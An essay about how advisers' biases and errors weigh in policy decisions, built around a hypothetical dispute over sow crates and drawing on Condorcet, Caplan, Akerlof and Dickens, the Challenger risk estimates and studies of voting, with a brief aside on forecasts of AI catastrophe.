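Suppose Ben instead asks Ana which study convinced her most. She names the one that followed 40 sows. Ben says the researchers recorded only weight and litter size, and asks whether she thinks a distressed sow would lose weight. Ana says she had assumed so but doesn't know. Ben asks, "Would you be less sure if the vet told us that distressed sows often don't lose weight?" She says she would, though not by much, because she has read two other studies.

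Then Ana asks Ben about the bar-biting he saw. "If the vet says sows in open pens do it just as much, will you stop using it in your leaflets?" Ben hesitates, because it is his best story, but he agrees. Ana admits she would be happier if he were wrong, since she eats a lot of pork. Ben says he would find it hard to be wrong after ten years. They write down both questions for the vet, along with what each has promised, and a neighbor offers to make the call so that neither has to report the answer.

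## How the scale of a policy changes the weight of a bias

Suppose the national government considers banning sow crates on every farm in the country and asks Ana and Ben for advice. They have the same motives and the same studies as they had at the town meeting, but many people would feel that a bias in either of them now matters far more. In some ways it does. A mistaken rule does more harm when it covers more farms, so the government should do more to avoid one. A small bias that millions of people share can decide a national vote, and officials make choices that other people have to live with. But a larger policy doesn't make Ana or Ben more likely to be wrong, and critics often reason as if it did.

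### What checking is worth

Suppose the government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that crates cause lasting distress, and plans to ban them. It has a 30 percent chance of making the wrong decision. For simplicity, assume that banning harmless crates would be as bad as allowing harmful ones. Before deciding, the government could pay for an independent study that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is right. If it follows the study, its chance of being wrong falls to 20 percent.

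The study is worth the reduction in the chance of error multiplied by the cost of an error. If it reduces that chance by 10 percentage points, it is worth $50 to a farmer who would lose $500 by choosing the wrong stall, and $10 million to a government whose mistake would cost $100 million. At a price of $300,000, the study would be well worth buying for the government but not for the farmer. Similarly, an adviser's bias that raised the chance of a wrong decision by one percentage point would cost the farmer $5 on average and the government $1 million.

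However large the policy, a study is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. If the study were right only 65 percent of the time, a finding of no distress would still leave distress about 56 percent likely, and the government would go ahead with the ban.

A good study is also worth less if ministers might not accept its result. If there is an even chance that they would ignore a finding of no distress, the study cuts their chance of error only from 30 to 25 percent, and its value falls from $10 million to $5 million. Before paying for a study, the government should therefore ask whether its ministers would act on an unwelcome result.

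### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose the government asks 10,000 people what percentage of crated sows have sores, and the true figure is 40%. Individual guesses are typically off by 20 points, some too high and some too low. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the random error in the average is 20 / √10,000, or 0.2 points.

Now suppose people also tend to guess 3 points too low, perhaps because most of them eat pork and would rather not picture the sores. Averaging doesn't remove this shared error. The average would be about 37, and asking a million people would only bring it closer to 37.

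Nobody would notice a lean of 3 points in one person, whose guess could easily be 20 points out. But once the government has asked more than about 44 people, the lean is larger than the random error in their average. With 10,000 people, the usual margin of error would give a range of 36.6 to 37.4, which looks precise but excludes the true value. The government is still right to consult many people, because their average is much better than almost any single guess, but it shouldn't treat the narrow margin as evidence that the average is right.

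Opposite biases of the same size cancel out only if they are equally common. Suppose people who eat pork guess 3 points too low and people who don't guess 3 points too high. If 90 percent of the public eats pork, the average is still 2.4 points too low. So even if the government is right to discount Ana's and Ben's reports equally, it could still get a biased answer by polling everyone, because more people share Ana's motive than Ben's.

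The effect on votes can be larger. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority would choose correctly between two options if each voter had the same chance of being right.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
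| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

With 10,001 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, about 5,101 vote correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 50. A correct majority needs only 5,001, so the majority is wrong only if the count falls about two standard deviations below average. If each voter is right 49 percent of the time, the same arithmetic makes the majority wrong about 98 percent of the time. This two-point difference in accuracy, which no test of an individual voter could detect, would decide nearly every election.

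These figures hold only if voters make their mistakes independently, which real voters don't. If 10,001 people each copied one of 101 local leaders with equal followings, the majority would be right only about 58 percent of the time, as if there were 101 voters. Or everyone might watch the same television report about crates, which is accurate 70 percent of the time. If each voter has a 55 percent chance of being right when the report is accurate and a 42 percent chance when it isn't, each is right about 51 percent of the time on average, as before. But the majority is right only about 70 percent of the time, however many people vote, because it is almost always right when the report is accurate and almost always wrong when it isn't.

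### Caplan's argument about voters

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that voters' errors lean the same way on many economic questions. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), he writes that the typical economist accepts that voters know little but thinks it doesn't matter, because some overestimate the benefits of immigration, for example, while others underestimate them. In his lecture notes *Systematic Bias Versus the Miracle of Aggregation*, Caplan says that this reasoning works only if ignorance produces random errors.

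Random errors would let a few informed people decide an election. Suppose a million people vote, and 99 percent of them know nothing and choose at random. Their votes split almost evenly, usually leaving one candidate ahead by about a thousand. The other 10,000 voters know which candidate is better, so the better candidate almost always wins. But if the uninformed voters favor the worse candidate by 51 to 49, they give that candidate a lead of 19,800 votes, which the 10,000 informed voters can't overcome.

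Caplan's main evidence in *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters* (2007) is a 1996 survey in which economists and the general public answered the same questions about the economy. He concludes that the public underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, treats employment as the measure of prosperity, and is too gloomy about the economy.

The survey shows that the public's answers differ systematically from those of economists, but this difference shows that the public is biased only if the economists are right. Economists know far more about the subject, which is a good reason to trust them over the average voter. But they learn from similar textbooks and from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the same answer alone. A systematic error can also arise without dissonance or any other motive. Someone who sees a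 factory close but doesn't see the jobs that cheaper imports create elsewhere may sincerely conclude that trade destroys jobs.

In the policy paper version of *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan recommends relying less on democracy and more on markets. A shopper who misjudges a product suffers for the mistake, while a voter who misjudges a policy loses almost nothing by it, since one vote rarely changes the result. This argument works when the buyer bears the consequences. It doesn't help with crates, because a shopper who wrongly thinks that sows are comfortable gets cheaper pork and isn't harmed by the mistake. The market would leave the question to shoppers, who have the same motive as voters and no more reason to correct their mistake.

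### Workers and managers who have accepted a risk

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens argued in 1982 that dissonance could justify safety laws. In their model, people who take a dangerous job don't like to think they made a foolish choice, so they come to believe that the job is safe. At first this belief does them no harm, since they can't do anything about the danger and the belief makes them less afraid. Later someone invents safety equipment worth its price, but they don't buy it. FEE, a free-market educational foundation, summarizes the model in an article on how economists have used dissonance to justify public policies.

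For example, suppose a machine has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a worker an injury that would cost him $50,000. A guard that prevents the injury costs $200 a year and saves him an average of $500. If he has persuaded himself that the chance is only 1 in 1,000, he thinks the guard is worth $50 a year and refuses it. He loses an average of $300 a year, and a thousand workers like him lose $300,000. A law requiring the guard would leave them better off, even though each would have refused it.

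Akerlof and Dickens offered this as a theory, and it doesn't show how many workers deceive themselves. Some of its premises are also disputed, including that higher wages attract people to dangerous jobs. Seabury, Reville and colleagues (2005), in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?*, report that studies have generally found higher pay for a greater risk of death, but only mixed evidence of it for other injuries. Dorman and Boden, in *Risk without reward*, call it a myth that wages fully compensate workers for danger. The blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) agrees and criticizes a *New York Times* article that imagined employers paying lumberjacks an extra $1,000 a year for a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

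If Dorman and Boden are right, the implications for dissonance are unclear. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, the students paid only $1 to lie changed their attitudes most, so a badly paid worker might have more need to tell himself that the job is safe. But a worker with no other job to choose from could blame his circumstances, as a student could blame an experimenter who gave him no choice.

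There is better evidence that some workers misjudge danger, whatever the reason. Singleton (2024), in *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life*, compared American workers' reports of their exposure to death with the death rates in their occupations. Among workers without a high school diploma, the two were almost unrelated. This could be because people in the deadliest jobs underestimate the risk. Singleton's earlier paper, *Behavioral Bias in Occupational Fatality Risk* (2021), found a similar pattern and showed in a model that a legal limit on job risk could raise welfare.

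Other explanations fit these results at least as well as dissonance. Chikitani points out that when people are uncertain about a job's dangers, optimists are more likely to take it. They would then underestimate the danger from their first day, without having changed their minds to justify the choice. Workers may also get used to a danger. Seabury and colleagues describe studies by Bernhard Zimolong in which construction workers and railway shunters underestimated the risks of routine tasks but overestimated the risks of rare tasks and those with a dangerous reputation. Someone trying to feel better about a dangerous job would have reason to play down both kinds of risk.

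The explanation affects which policy would work. Telling workers about a risk may be enough if they don't know about it, but it may not be if they don't want to know, and then the case for requiring the guard is stronger. In a 1991 article for the Cato Institute, the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that many workers do learn. He attributed a third of all resignations in manufacturing to workers who found out about a job's risks and thought the pay too low. He also warned that governments often adopt policies that repeat the public's mistakes about risk instead of correcting them.

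A worker who refuses a guard mainly endangers himself, but a manager who decides that a factory doesn't need guards endangers everyone in it. If he approved the machines in the first place, he also has a motive to believe they are safe. For example, when the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more disasters would have been about one in a million.

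The managers may have been reducing dissonance over earlier launches, protecting a budget, or misunderstanding the engineering. NASA didn't need to know which to see that it should listen to the engineers, because asking them would have taken almost no effort and the managers' confidence put other people's lives at risk.

### Voters who have already chosen

Voters also have a past decision to defend. Someone who helped elect a president may be reluctant to admit that he is doing badly, and if millions of people feel this way, a bad president could win again. *Sticking with Your Vote* (Washington and Mullainathan, 2009) tested whether voting for a president makes people think better of him. Because people who vote tend to have stronger opinions to begin with, simply comparing voters with nonvoters wouldn't answer this. The study instead used the minimum voting age to compare people of almost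 the same age, some of whom turned 18 just in time for the election and some of whom just missed it.

Two years after presidential elections, Americans who had been old enough to vote were two to three times as polarized in their opinions of the president as comparable people who had been too young. Among those who identified with the president's party, people who had been old enough to vote rated him almost 10 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 than those who had not.

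That is a surprisingly large effect, because fewer than half of the eligible people in the data had voted. If eligibility changed opinions only through voting, the average effect on those who voted would be about 9.3 / 0.48, or 19 points. Eligibility might also have affected opinions in other ways, such as by leading people to follow the campaign more closely or talk about it with their parents.

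It also matters whether the effect lasts until people vote again. *Correcting Mistakes* (Elinder, 2009) used the same method with surveys taken in the weeks before Swedish elections from 1979 to 2002. Around 80 to 90 percent of first-time voters in Sweden took part, so the eligible group contained far fewer non-voters. Elinder compared 556 people of similar ages, some of whom had been eligible at the previous election. Eligibility had not made supporters of the prime minister's party like it more. The estimated effect was -1.25 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about -8.0 to 5.5. An effect as large as the American one is therefore unlikely.

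Elinder also reexamined the American surveys taken just before the next presidential election. The effect was 1.8 points, about 80 percent smaller than the effect two years after an election, but the confidence interval runs from about -5.4 to 9.1, so this result alone can't rule out a fairly large effect. The Swedish evidence is more convincing, though Swedes vote for parties and might feel less committed to a party than Americans do to a president.

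If the effect does fade, it may be because people gradually forget their old vote, or because they reconsider it when they have a new decision to make. Elinder couldn't tell which. Either way, the results give little support to Mullainathan and Washington's suggestion that dissonance helps explain why sitting politicians so often win reelection. A bias can appear in millions of people in the middle of a president's term and have little effect on the next election.

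### Larger stakes on both sides

Someone might tell the government that listening to Ana is too risky when millions of sows are at stake, and someone else could say the same about listening to Ben when thousands of farmers' livelihoods are at stake. Both treat the size of the policy as if it were evidence about who is right.

One kind of mistake is usually worse than the other, though we assumed earlier that they were equally bad. Let A be how bad it is to ban harmless crates, and B how bad it is to allow harmful ones. The town should ban crates if the probability that they cause lasting distress is greater than A / (A + B). Suppose that a needless ban would cost the town's farmers $1 million, and the residents consider it three times as bad to leave sows in distress. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 percent. If the government faces the same choice for 500 such towns, A and B are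 both 500 times as large, so the threshold is still 25 percent.

People who doubt that crates are harmful can still have a good reason to support a ban if they think wrongly allowing crates would be the worse mistake. But that reason applies in a single town too. How sure they need to be changes with scale only if the harm from one mistake grows faster than the harm from the other. For example, a town's ban might move the crates to the next town, while a national ban might increase imports from countries that allow them. The government should estimate those effects separately, because they don't depend on what Ana eats.

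A national rule also puts every farm under one decision. If 500 towns decided separately, each with an independent 30 percent chance of error, about 150 would choose the wrong rule. A single national decision with the same chance of error would be wrong in all 500 towns or in none. The average number of towns with the wrong rule is the same, but when towns have different rules, researchers can compare them and the towns can correct their mistakes. A national ban leaves no crate farms in the country to compare with the others.

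A bigger role can change an adviser's motives. If a national charity offers Ben a job running its campaign, or pork producers start paying Ana to speak, each has something new to gain. The government should take the job or the money into account, but either would also matter in a dispute over one farm.

Forecasts about advanced AI raise the same problem with much higher stakes. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems that seek power at about 5 percent, and he later raised it to about 10 percent. The AI researcher Nate Soares put the danger from AI above 90 percent. Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen for a disaster, while Soares listed things that would all have to go right to avoid one. The choice of list can greatly change the estimate. If each list has six items and each item has a 60 percent chance of happening, the chance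 of disaster is about 5 percent (0.6⁶) with the first kind of list and about 95 percent with the second.

A forecaster may be attached to a hopeful future or to a reputation for giving warnings, and has few past cases to learn from. Small biases can also add up. If biases in choosing what to read, judging it and remembering it each raise the odds by 10 percent, a forecaster who should be at 50 percent ends up at 57. If she also relies on colleagues whose biases raise the odds by the same total amount again, she ends up at 64. Overconfidence that would do little harm in everyday life could be disastrous when someone is deciding whether to build a dangerous system. This is a strong reason to test such systems and to ask forecasters how they could be wrong, but it doesn't tell us whether Carlsmith or Soares is closer to the truth.

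### Checks for a national rule

The government can start by asking its advisers to disclose their interests, which takes almost no effort. If Ana's brother manufactures crates, officials should know. But they still have to guess how much her interest has affected her advice. Disclosure can even backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

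An independent study helps more, because officials can rely on evidence that neither Ana nor Ben produced. The government should choose the researchers for their methods and publish the results whatever they are. Even researchers with no stake in the result can make the same mistake. Suppose two laboratories each have a 20 percent chance of reaching the wrong answer. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 4 percent of the time. If they use the same unreliable hormone test, both could be wrong nearly 20 percent of the time, and their agreement would add almost no evidence. It would be better for one to measure hormones and the other to record injuries and behavior.

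The government should also commit itself before the results arrive, as Ana and Ben could over the university's study, by announcing which findings would lead to a ban. Ministers could still break the promise, but only openly. But criteria fixed in advance don't help much if they are badly chosen. Supporters of the crates could propose a measure that hardly ever detects distress, and supporters of a ban could propose one that detects it in every farm animal.

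Opponents who plan a study together are well placed to catch this. Ana has a motive to notice a measure that would make any sow look distressed, and Ben has a motive to notice one that would miss severe distress. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked this way on expert intuition, which Klein had tended to trust and Kahneman to doubt. In 2009 they agreed that it is reliable mainly where situations follow regular patterns and experts get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players often have these conditions, but an adviser on a national crate ban doesn't, so neither Ana's feel for pigs nor Ben's impressions from farm visits should settle the matter.

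Joint studies are slow, and an opponent who benefits from delay can keep raising objections. The government could set a deadline and let an independent researcher settle whatever Ana and Ben still disagree about. It could also start the ban in a few randomly chosen regions, so researchers can compare them with the rest of the country before the rule covers every farm.

Ana and Ben agree to count sores, measure hormones and film the sows for a full week, so that nobody can pick an hour that suits their view. Each writes down a prediction. But they have argued so long about what happens inside the crates that neither thinks to record the injuries sows cause one another when they fight in open pens. The vet who reads their plan adds those injuries to the list.
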